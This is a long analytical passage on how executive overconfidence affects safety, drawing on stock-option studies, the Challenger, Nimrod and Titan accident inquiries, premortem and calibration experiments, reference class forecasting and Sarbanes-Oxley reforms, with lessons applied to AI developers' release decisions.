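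The study can't entirely separate the effects of incentives from those of beliefs. Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found that boards give overconfident executives more of their pay in options and stock. Some of the extra recalls may therefore result from the overconfidence of executives who receive options rather than from the options themselves. In *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, Adam Wowak told Morgenson (2015) that options might make chief executives "ignore the downside potential" of some actions. An executive who stops thinking about a danger because she is paid to take risks may come to underestimate it.

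The link was weaker for chief executives who had been in the job longer, and almost absent for founders. The researchers suggest that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. If the same is true at AI developers, changing a founder's pay may have little effect on her release decisions. Changing the pay of the hired executives who report to her could still matter.

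Recall counts also depend on how readily a company finds and admits faults, as well as on how dangerous its products are. A careful company may recall more products than a careless one because it finds faults the other would miss. If option pay makes executives both less cautious about launching products and slower to admit faults, the two effects on recall counts would partly cancel out. Similarly, an AI developer that reports many incidents may have worse safeguards or better monitoring.

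### Equipment or pace at an AI developer

The studies of injuries suggest that how an executive's boldness affects safety depends on how she acts on it. An AI executive who is too optimistic about research might spend heavily on security, misuse detection and new ways to test models. Some of these projects would be poor investments for shareholders but would make the models safer. The same optimism could lead her to shorten testing and give her safety staff more models to assess in less time. Chen and colleagues' findings on workload match this second case more closely.

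A new industrial press usually does the same job as the old one with less risk to its operator. New computing hardware can help an AI developer run more safety tests, but it also lets the developer train more capable models, which may be dangerous in new ways. Banerjee and colleagues' explanation therefore applies to an AI developer only if a good part of the extra spending goes into safeguards.

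Outsiders could check this if developers published testing time and safety staff per model. If both rise as spending grows, the bold executive may be funding better safeguards. If both fall while releases become more frequent, the executive is putting speed first. Total safety spending would not be enough to tell the difference, because it can double while the number of models to test triples.

### Why worker injuries are a weak substitute

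Companies bear much of the cost when their own workers are hurt. Banerjee and colleagues cite an average compensation cost of at least $40,000 and find that companies with more accidents had lower profits and market values relative to their assets a year later. Workers can also complain, join a union or leave. People harmed by someone else's misuse of an AI model often have no such influence over the developer.

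Ordinary injuries also happen often enough for executives to correct mistaken beliefs. If a company usually has 300 injuries a year and a faster pace of work raises this to 390, managers can see that something has changed. Catastrophes at AI developers are too rare to provide this kind of feedback. If overconfidence does harm even where feedback is regular, it could do more at these developers, but injury studies can't show how much more.

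The causes also differ, because a factory's safety depends mostly on its machines and how people work with them, while a developer must also expect outsiders to look for ways around its safeguards. One weakness they find can affect everyone who uses the model. A low rate of minor failures is poor evidence that nobody will find such a weakness, just as a low rate of cuts and falls is poor evidence that a chemical plant won't explode.

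Injury counts may be unreliable because employers record most of the data themselves. A RAND Europe review cites research showing that bonuses tied to past injury figures can encourage underreporting. An AI developer that paid executives for low numbers of reported incidents could create the same problem.

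## Accident investigations

Official inquiries into disasters can often show what an executive knew when she made a decision, because investigators collect internal documents and question the people involved. Studies of injuries and recalls can't show this, although they compare many companies. Inquiries into the losses of the Space Shuttle Challenger, a British military aircraft and the submersible Titan all describe people who trusted a machine more than the evidence justified, though only Titan belonged to a company run by its founder.

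### Challenger

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had let hot gas escape from one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

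NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two Shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If every flight carried a 1 in 100 risk of losing the Shuttle, the chance of two or more losses was 39%. If the risk was 1 in 100,000, the chance was about one in a million.

This comparison slightly favours the engineers, because Feynman collected the estimates after Challenger exploded. The 110 later flights are a fairer test, although NASA had redesigned the boosters by then.

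| Record | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No loss in the 24 flights before Challenger's last | 79% | 99.98% |
| At least one loss in the 110 flights afterwards | 67% | 0.11% |
| At least two losses in all 135 flights | 39% | 0.00009% |

Someone who initially thought the engineers' and managers' estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a 44% chance of being right after the 24 safe flights. To support the managers' estimate from flight records alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

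Feynman thought earlier flights had given plenty of warning, which officials misread as reassurance. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on several missions, once to a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of a full radius, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. Nobody understood why the erosion varied between flights, so nobody could rule out erosion three times as deep on the next one. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice the predicted values.

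The standards for the main engines had slipped in a similar way. NASA at first followed the aviation regulator's rule that two sample engines must run without failure for twice the time being certified. For the turbine blades in one fuel pump, it eventually set a limit of 1,375 seconds, even though it had already found a crack at that running time. About two-thirds of the blade sets that ran for longer also had cracks. NASA could still say that no engine had failed because it now counted a blade as a failure only if it broke, not if it cracked.

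Engineers also disagreed with each other. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the main engines, put the chance of an engine-caused failure at 1 in 10,000, while NASA engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's estimate was much closer to management's than to the consultant's.

Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had a better basis for an estimate. He had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 24. He thought a mature rocket might fail 1 time in 50, and that special care might bring this below 1 in 100. This is reference class forecasting, which estimates a project's outcome from the record of similar finished projects. NASA officials rejected the comparison because those rockets had carried no crew. They wrote in 1985 that with people aboard, the probability of success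 was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' estimate of the Shuttle's reliability and did not choose between them. The managers may have exaggerated to protect NASA's funding, or they may have sincerely believed the estimate because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Only the second would be overconfidence. He also blamed the launch schedule. Engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original standards, so people found plausible reasons to relax them.

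### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

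The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, but Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*). He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Parallel Project Training's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks from a hot-air duct and the mid-air refuelling equipment, and so prevented the accident.

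Thirty years of flying provides more evidence than 24 Shuttle launches, but the aircraft changed during that time. The refuelling equipment was a later modification, so the years before it was added provided no evidence about its dangers. The aircraft had also grown old, and a long record can make people more confident in a machine while its parts wear out. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, listed neglect of ageing among the faults of military safety cases, along with a lack of input from the people who operated the equipment.

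The assumption of safety also made the safety case almost useless as evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an aircraft has a serious hidden fault. If a thorough review would find such a fault 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.4%. If reviewers who expect to find nothing would notice it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 16.7%. An executive who reads just the conclusion can't tell which kind of review produced it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as an exercise in documentation instead of analysis. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would start by looking for danger.

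The Nimrod accident is hard to attribute to an overconfident leader. Haddon-Cave blamed "incompetence, complacency and cynicism" for the safety case, and only complacency resembles overconfidence. A cynical author may not care whether the aircraft is safe, and an incompetent one may look for faults and miss them. In a later speech, *“PIPER 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, he also mentioned funding cuts and a major reorganisation at the Ministry between 2000 and 2005. These would have made a thorough review harder even for people with serious doubts.

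### Titan

The submersible Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the *Titanic*, killing all five people aboard. The pilot was Stockton Rush, co-founder and chief executive of OceanGate, which built the vessel. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) traces warnings about OceanGate's submersibles back more than five years. The warnings concerned two hulls, because the company scrapped the first in 2019. Both were carbon fibre cylinders glued to titanium ends, a much less familiar design for deep water than a metal sphere.

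In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first submersible and listed 26 components that needed repair or further attention. In a two-hour meeting with Rush, who recorded it, he argued for more tests of the hull. OceanGate fired him four days later. More than 20 submersible experts then signed a letter urging Rush to follow established safety practices. Rush received a draft and called the organiser to complain.

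That December, Rush took the submersible down to 3,939 metres alone. The company announced that this single dive "completely" validated its engineering, although each acoustic sensor had recorded 153 noises from the hull. In April 2019 Karl Stanley, an experienced submersible pilot, joined a deep dive and heard cracks like gunshots. He warned Rush by email that part of the hull was probably breaking down. Tony Nissen, the director of engineering, refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* expedition, and Rush had to schedule more test dives. Before one of them, a pilot found a crack more than a metre long in the hull.

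Nissen's refusal had stopped the expedition, but OceanGate did not tell its customers about the crack. It blamed the cancellation on problems with a support ship, and fired Nissen in July. Rush then insisted on carbon fibre for the second hull as well. OceanGate tested that hull on 11 dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking paying passengers to the wreck at 3,840 metres.

Rush relied on acoustic sensors to detect damage to the hull. He often said that the system would give ample warning if a hull that had gone quiet began to make noise again. By this standard, the system worked, since OceanGate's log shows no acoustic events on the 2021 expedition and 120 per sensor in 2022. On 15 July 2022, as Titan was returning from its 80th dive, those aboard heard a loud bang. Measurements of how the hull deformed under pressure changed after that dive, but OceanGate plotted them against time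 instead of depth, which hid the change. Rush said the bang was probably the submersible shifting in its frame. Nobody removed the inner lining to inspect the hull, and Titan dived to the *Titanic* again four days later.

The Coast Guard believes that the bang was layers of carbon fibre separating. If so, the dives that Titan survived afterwards made it more dangerous. The Shuttle calculation treats each flight as an independent trial with the same risk, but a damaged hull can get weaker with every dive. Even if the risk had stayed constant, the second hull's 13 safe dives to *Titanic* depth would have been weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about 21% per dive.

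Few outsiders could stop OceanGate. Rush complained that classification societies, the private bodies that check vessels against technical standards, held back innovation. When the company asked about registering Titan in the Bahamas and learned that the vessel would need such a check, it dropped the idea. It also called its paying passengers "mission specialists", which the Coast Guard considers a way around the rules on carrying passengers. The board of directors met regularly, but Rush controlled what its members were told. A retired admiral on the board could not remember any director objecting to a plan.

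Lochridge's warning also failed for reasons unrelated to Rush's confidence. In February 2018 he complained to the safety regulator OSHA that OceanGate had fired him for raising safety concerns. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the message never reached the person responsible. OSHA had a backlog and never began its own investigation. OceanGate sued Lochridge in June, and he withdrew the complaint in December, worn out by the dispute.

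There is unusually good evidence that Rush sincerely believed in Titan. He piloted it himself and lent the company $1.85 million in its last year. An executive who expected the hull to fail would have been very unlikely to do either, unless he had a great appetite for risk. But a leader can overstate the evidence for something he believes, and Rush misled other people about Titan's record. The passenger waiver for the last expedition stated that the submersible had made "fewer than 90 dives", but only 35 of those were with the second hull. The rest were with the first hull, which had cracked.

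OceanGate was also under financial pressure. It had already spent its customers' fares and could not refund them, and in 2023 it asked employees to postpone their salaries. An engineering director who wanted to bring Titan home for inspection after the 2022 season was told that shipping it would cost too much. Titan instead spent about seven months outdoors in Newfoundland, through frost and thaw, and OceanGate never replied to an offer to cover it for 1,750 Canadian dollars. Rush did not replace the director after he left. The Coast Guard attributes Rush's decision to keep diving to a combination of financial pressure, operational demands and overconfidence, and does not try to separate them. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), a separate report by the US transport-safety board, criticises OceanGate's engineering process. An inadequate process can produce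 a weak hull even when the chief executive is not overconfident.

### Hindsight

Inquiries are most useful when they trace a warning from person to person. The Titan investigators could establish what Lochridge wrote, who read it, what Rush answered and how soon the company fired Lochridge, which no study based on stock options can do. Warnings can also fail at different points. Lochridge's warning reached Rush, the chief executive, who rejected it. At NASA, by Feynman's account, the engineers' estimate may never have properly reached the managers. The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case failed to produce a warning. An organisation that has only made it easier for staff to speak up would still be exposed to a leader who rejects warnings, as Rush did.

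Accident investigators know the outcome, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The Coast Guard writes that the threat of an implosion grew "to almost a certainty". Nobody calculated such a probability before the last dive, and the board's own engineers could not determine afterwards whether the glue or the carbon fibre had failed first. Records from before the accident, such as Stanley's email, the recording of the 2018 meeting and the dive log, partly solve this problem because hindsight did not affect their contents, but investigators still choose which records to emphasise. Later testimony is less reliable, especially from people who left on bad terms. One contractor testified that when she asked about the bang, a manager told her she lacked an "explorer mindset", but the manager disputes her account.

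Hindsight also makes individual warnings look more decisive than they were. Suppose engineers object before 20 of every 100 launches, and the only disaster is in one of those 20. An inquiry will correctly find that managers ignored a clear warning, but the managers will also have seen 19 launches go ahead without disaster despite objections. An objection raises the estimated risk of disaster from 1% to 5%, which may well justify a delay but does not make the disaster obvious.

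### Leaders who had no accident

Governments hold inquiries after disasters, so the reports can't show how often equally confident leaders avoid disaster. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a dangerous new technology and three have a fatal accident, each under a leader who dismissed warnings. If only 30 of the 1,000 leaders dismissed warnings, 10% of those 30 had an accident and none of the others did, which is strong evidence that dismissing warnings is dangerous. If 970 dismissed warnings, only 0.3% of them had an accident, and there would be a 91% chance that all three accidents happened under such leaders even if dismissing warnings made no difference. The inquiry reports could be identical in both situations.

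Comparisons within a case can help a little. The U.S. Coast Guard notes that commercial submersibles had a strong safety record under the established rules that OceanGate avoided. This is some evidence that outside certification improves safety, but it doesn't show what effect confidence had, because operators who followed the rules may have been just as sure of their vessels.

Feynman saw no sign in the Shuttle's flight software work of the slipping standards he had found in the boosters and engines. A team separate from the programmers checked the software, looking for faults as a demanding customer would. It treated any error at that stage as serious, and such errors had turned up only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these tests to save money. The team worked for the same overconfident organisation, so its separate position and strict rules may have protected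 it. Software is also easier to test than a rocket, because a program can fail in a simulator without destroying anything.

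## Tests of decision procedures

An accident inquiry can't show how a decision would have turned out if people had made it differently. Experiments can get closer, because researchers can give two groups the same plan and have only one use a procedure meant to curb overconfidence. Psychologists have run such experiments on premortems, calibration training and lists of unknowns. The evidence for reference class forecasting comes mainly from real construction projects.

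### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein described the steps in *Performing a project premortem* (2007). After briefing the team on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until all the reasons have been recorded. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

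In *The premortem*, Collins retells Klein's example of a military software project. During the premortem, someone who had kept quiet until then pointed out that the program wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would help, but they had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein also wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. Writers on management often repeat this, but it misreports the 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington that Klein cites. In that study, people who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who thought it might happen. As Collins points out, the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

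Gallop and Bischoff did assess quality in a 2016 experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. They randomly assigned participants to teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics graded the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at identifying serious problems that the planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario. These results are much better evidence than a count of reasons, although the 101 participants formed only about 17 to 25 teams.

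Most other experiments have measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 students to evaluate a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu in one of five ways, including a premortem, a critique, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. But when the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the premortem group. A leader who ends a premortem by listing remedies may therefore regain much of her lost confidence, whether or not the remedies would work.

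In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, premortems had about the same effect on people working alone as on groups, though a study of that size could easily miss a moderate difference.

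### Lower confidence and better decisions

Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were overconfident. Suppose a team gives its plan an 80% chance of success, and a premortem lowers this to 60%. If the true chance is 50%, the team's expected Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.26. If the true chance is 80%, the score gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.20. The students' plans had no outcomes to compare with their ratings, so these experiments can't show whether the premortem made anyone better calibrated.

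*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) examined what people did after a premortem. Its three studies and a pilot involved 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, and others imagined that they had succeeded, imagined an outcome that could be good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But the people who did it were no more likely to take steps to improve their results, such as doing more research or changing their prediction.

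They also blamed more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. An executive who did the exercise this way could become less confident but think she could do nothing about the dangers she had listed. However, the participants were judging their own predictions and goals, and Klein designed the premortem for teams. Colleagues who have to read their reasons aloud to each other may find it harder to blame things outside their control.

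Premortems seem to have improved the performance of army cadets. In one experiment, 52 cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used a premortem for half and a standard military method of evaluating plans for the rest. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and took no longer to plan or finish. The tasks were short and had quick results, so the cadets had little chance to forget or ignore what they had written down.

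Pretending that the plan has already failed may not be essential. When 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem did not produce significantly more problems or solutions than those who imagined the worst case, although the two methods led people to different kinds of problem. In a later experiment with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons.

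On longer projects, teams may identify a danger and still not act on it. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams that did a premortem early in a year-long video game project. The teams thought of an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. They often listed excessive complexity, such as having too many levels, but few of them scaled back their designs. An AI developer's staff could likewise agree that a testing schedule is too short and still keep to the release date.

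EFCOG, an association of contractors that run American nuclear facilities, reviewed 39 premortems carried out on real projects at one such facility, the Savannah River Site, over almost eight years. It concluded that they were very good at drawing out risks. EFCOG chose to study the technique because the site already considered it a success, so the review was not a neutral test.

### Calibration training

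In calibration training, people answer many questions, state how likely each answer is to be right, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Someone who was 90% sure of each of 40 answers and got 30 right learns that she was right only 75% of the time at that level. People can also practise by giving ranges they are 80% sure contain the true value, then counting how many do.

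In *Training for Calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each, with detailed feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. Training can therefore be short, but people who learn to judge their confidence on one type of question may have to learn again for another.

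The largest trials were part of forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored over four years. Volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events around the world. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to less than an hour of training, which taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, found that the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the control group. A drop from 0.20 to 0.18, for example, would be a 10% improvement.

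Brier scores also improve with knowledge, so Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) measured overconfidence separately over three years of the tournament and found that training reduced it. The forecasters were only about 3 points too confident on average and had much less to correct than the finance chiefs, who learned little from years of missed forecasts. The gains carried over to events that no trainee had seen before, but the questions were still about world affairs. The results don't show that training would also help forecasters judge how reliable a safeguard is.

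People may forecast better if they train on cases from their own field. Russo and Schoemaker (1992), in *Managing Overconfidence*, describe how Shell trained its new geologists. Of the wells they gave a 40% chance of producing oil, only one or two in ten did. Shell gave them past cases to estimate and then told them what the drilling had found, and their estimates came to match the results. This is an anecdote, since there was no control group. An AI developer could still copy the method cheaply by showing its executives the evidence available before an old safety test, asking for a forecast and then revealing the result.

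Training of this kind does little to help people distinguish a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 1,000 risk, because such events are too rare to give useful feedback. A developer's clean record has the same limitation.

### Listing unknowns

A quicker exercise is to list what one doesn't know before stating one's confidence. Someone guessing which of two cities has more people might write that she doesn't know whether the figures include the suburbs or how fast either city has grown, then give her answer and how likely it is to be right.

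In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2017) tested whether considering unknowns reduces overconfidence. In their first study, people wrote down their thoughts while answering trivia questions, and those who thought more about missing information were less overconfident. People who think this way may differ in other respects, so in two further studies the researchers told some participants to list unknowns. This reduced overconfidence substantially, and it worked better than an older technique in which people consider why the other answer might be right.

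Walters and colleagues found that listing unknowns lowered people's confidence on subjects where they had been overconfident, but not where they had been well calibrated or underconfident. They could show this because they used trivia questions, which have known answers against which to check confidence. This is better evidence of improved calibration than any from the premortem experiments, which mostly recorded a fall in confidence without establishing that it was justified.

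Still, trivia questions are much simpler than decisions about a new technology, and the people answering them had no stake in any particular answer. An executive can also list only the unknowns she thinks of. Asking her safety staff to write their own lists before seeing hers would probably help, for the same reason that Klein has people write alone before anyone speaks.

### How reference class forecasting works

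People can know that their forecasts are usually too optimistic and still trust the next one. Students told Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) that they had finished about two-thirds of their past projects later than expected. In reference class forecasting, the method Louis Ullian applied to the Shuttle, forecasters try to avoid this error by setting aside the details of the new project at first.

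The forecaster collects a group of similar finished projects, the reference class, and works out how far each one missed its original estimate. She arranges these misses from smallest to largest and decides how much risk of an overrun to accept. If she wants an 80% chance of staying within budget, she raises her estimate by enough to have covered the overruns on 80% of the past projects.

In 2003 the UK government made it compulsory for large public projects to add a percentage, which it calls an uplift, to their cost estimates. A review of 50 earlier projects had found that they cost 38% more than planned on average. Oxford Global Projects recalculated the uplifts for the Department for Transport in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), using about 7,000 projects from around the world. The overruns are relative to the basic cost estimate,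 before any allowance for risk.

| Type of project | Projects (of which UK) | Median overrun at final approval | Mean overrun at final approval | Uplift for 80% certainty at final approval | Uplift for 80% certainty at first approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 (18) | 19% | 30% | 60% | 121% |
| Roads | 977 (202) | 16% | 22% | 47% | 108% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 117 (6) | 20% | 28% | 62% | 123% |
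| Buildings | 149 (25) | 13% | 44% | 84% | 145% |
| IT | 5,303 (171) | 0% | 42% | 50% | 111% |

A railway with a basic estimate of £100 million at final approval would need a budget of £119 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance. At the first approval, when the plans are still vague, it would need £221 million for an 80% chance.

The median cost overrun for IT projects was zero, but the mean was 42% because a minority of projects went far over budget. *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed the work for the department, therefore recommended using the mean rather than the median to set contingencies. It also expressed reservations about leaving out the most extreme 5% of results at each end before calculating the means. In a forecast of harm from AI, those extremes would include most of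 the danger.

The reviewers found the analysis rigorous on the whole, but they couldn't replicate it because the data were confidential. They also asked for a test of how well the uplifts predicted projects left out of the calculation. The figures for the first approval look particularly doubtful. For all five types in the table, the uplift for 80% certainty is exactly 61 points higher at the first approval than at the last. Railways and IT systems are unlikely to have produced the same difference independently, so the analysts probably applied one general adjustment to every type.

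### Whether the uplifts worked

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 39 large transport projects that the British government approved after 2003. They went over budget by 5% on average, compared with 38% in the earlier review. The paper also compared them with 68 American projects whose planners had used computer simulations of risk instead. The British government set budgets intended to be enough for half of its projects, and 62% stayed within them. The American government aimed for 70%, but only 53% of its projects stayed within budget.

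The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the benefit. The earlier review covered different projects, and British planning may have improved for other reasons. Park counted only finished projects, so some of the worst ones, which governments had cancelled, are missing. The budgets also include the money set aside for risk, so a larger uplift makes an overrun less likely even if the project's cost doesn't change.

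The comparison with the United States is also less clear than it looks. Average overruns were similar, at 5.3% in Britain and 7.7% in America. The gap became large only after Park raised the British budgets to the level that would be enough 70% of the time, which turned the British overrun into a 4.7% underspend. Park reports a *p*-value of 0.03 for this difference, but the published averages and spreads imply that the test was one-sided. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

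Individual projects remained hard to predict. One British project overran by 176%, and British results varied more widely than American ones. The uplifts may have corrected the average error, but they didn't help planners identify which projects would overrun badly.

Some planners underestimate costs on purpose to get their projects approved. Bent Flyvbjerg, who introduced reference class forecasting to transport planning, doubted that it would help much where this was the main problem. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped originate the method, thought it could correct both deliberate and honest errors if an independent body checked the forecasts. Park agrees with Kahneman, because overruns fell even though British planners had strong political reasons to understate costs. If Park is right, an AI developer might be able to correct an executive's forecast without knowing whether she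 is overconfident or distorting the figures on purpose.

Planners can also adapt to the correction. If a sponsor wants a £100 million budget and knows that officials will add 40%, she can submit an estimate of £71 million. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of 61 articles, recommends that the people who make the original estimate not adjust it themselves. The review found substantial support for the method, but many of the favourable studies were small or tested it only on finished projects. A long study of one Danish public project worth billions of kroner found no improvement in its estimates.

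Higher estimates can also stop good projects. The review describes a study of 57 hydropower projects that the World Bank financed. Reference class forecasts would have led the bank to reject some projects that lost money, but also some that produced a net benefit. A developer that added a large margin to every estimate of danger would similarly hold back some safe models.

Other critics, including Peter Love and colleagues, argue that cost overruns come mostly from complexity, uncertainty and ordinary mistakes rather than overconfidence, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. If they are right, adding an uplift to the estimate can still improve the budget, but a smaller overrun wouldn't show that anyone had been overconfident.

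### Projects without precedents

Narrowing a reference class makes its projects more alike but can leave too few to learn from. Oxford Global Projects considered a class of fewer than 20 projects too small, so it recommended international figures for British railways, bridges and tunnels. Nobody had built a fusion power plant, so there was no reference class of such plants. Cantarelli and colleagues cite researchers who suggest using other projects that were equally new and complex. Planners also tend to exaggerate how unusual their project is. NASA's managers may have done so when they rejected Ullian's comparison with earlier rockets.

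AI developers have no record of catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. They could instead forecast something that happens more often, such as an outsider bypassing a major safeguard within six months of a release. Suppose this had happened after 10 of 40 earlier releases across the industry. An executive who put the chance for her next model at 2% would have to explain why it was so much safer than the others. With only 40 releases, though, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be wide, from about 14% to 40%.

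Old releases become less relevant as models get more capable. One remedy in the review is to give the most similar cases more weight. Suppose the safeguard failed after 1 of 10 older releases and 2 of 4 recent ones. If all 14 count equally, the failure rate is 21%. If each recent release counts three times, it is 32%. The executive should set the weights before she sees the resulting rate, because otherwise she could choose weights that favour release.

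Near misses can extend the record to more serious harms. Suppose one release in 20 leads to a near miss, and one near miss in 50 would turn into a disaster. The risk of disaster is then 1 in 1,000 per release. A developer can count its near misses, but it has to guess how often one would become a disaster. If the true figure is one in five, the risk is 1 in 100. A developer could easily make an error of this size if several of its safeguards share a weakness, because they would fail together.

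People may also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) found that people who knew about past near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't. NASA officials reasoned similarly about the Shuttle's eroded O-rings. To guard against this, a developer would have to decide in advance what counts as a near miss, and record each one as a partial failure even if nobody was hurt.

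## Natural experiments on boards, disclosure and lawsuits

An overconfident chief executive is unlikely to volunteer for a premortem or a course in calibration. A law can require independent directors, make her publish unwelcome figures or expose her to lawsuits without her consent. New laws also help researchers study the effects of such measures, because they change many companies at once for reasons that have little to do with any one of them. Most such evidence on overconfidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms.

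### What the reforms required

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, only independent directors may sit on a listed company's audit committee, which oversees its accounts. An independent director doesn't work for the company and has no other significant ties to it. The Act also made chief executives personally certify financial reports and made managers disclose how well the company's internal controls worked. It barred audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audited and raised the penalties for fraud.

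When the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began requiring that most directors be independent, they exempted companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes. The rule therefore doesn't bind Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has voting control.

### Overconfident executives before and after

In *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015) tested whether the reforms restrained overconfident chief executives in particular. Their 2014 working version, *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence*, gives the detailed figures. To measure overconfidence, they took the options each chief executive could have exercised but hadn't, and divided the average gain available per option by the share price. In one version of the test, they counted the top quarter of executives each year as overconfident.

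They then compared the investment gap between these executives' companies and the rest before 2002 with the gap from 2002 onward. Before the reforms, an overconfident executive's company invested more in buildings and equipment each year than similar companies in its industry, by 0.90% of its assets. Afterwards the difference was 0.23% of its assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets, the extra spending fell from $9.0 million a year to $2.3 million. Anything that changed investment equally at all companies, such as a recession, cancels out of this comparison.

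| Gap between overconfident chief executives and the rest | Before 2002 | From 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in buildings and equipment, % of assets | +0.90 | +0.23 |
| Beta, the percentage move in the shares when the market moves 1% | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Share-price swings specific to the company | +7% | +4% |
| Operating profit, % of assets | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Operating profit in the year after an acquisition, % of assets | −1.8 | +0.4 |
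| Market value of the shares, divided by assets | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Dividends, % of assets | −0.10 | −0.04 |

The changes in risk and investment are large compared with the original gaps. The changes in profit and value are modest compared with the average company's profit of 8.5% of its assets and market value of 1.3 times its assets, but they suggest that the spending the executives gave up was mostly wasteful. Before the reforms, investors placed a lower value on research and capital spending under overconfident executives, and this discount disappeared afterwards.

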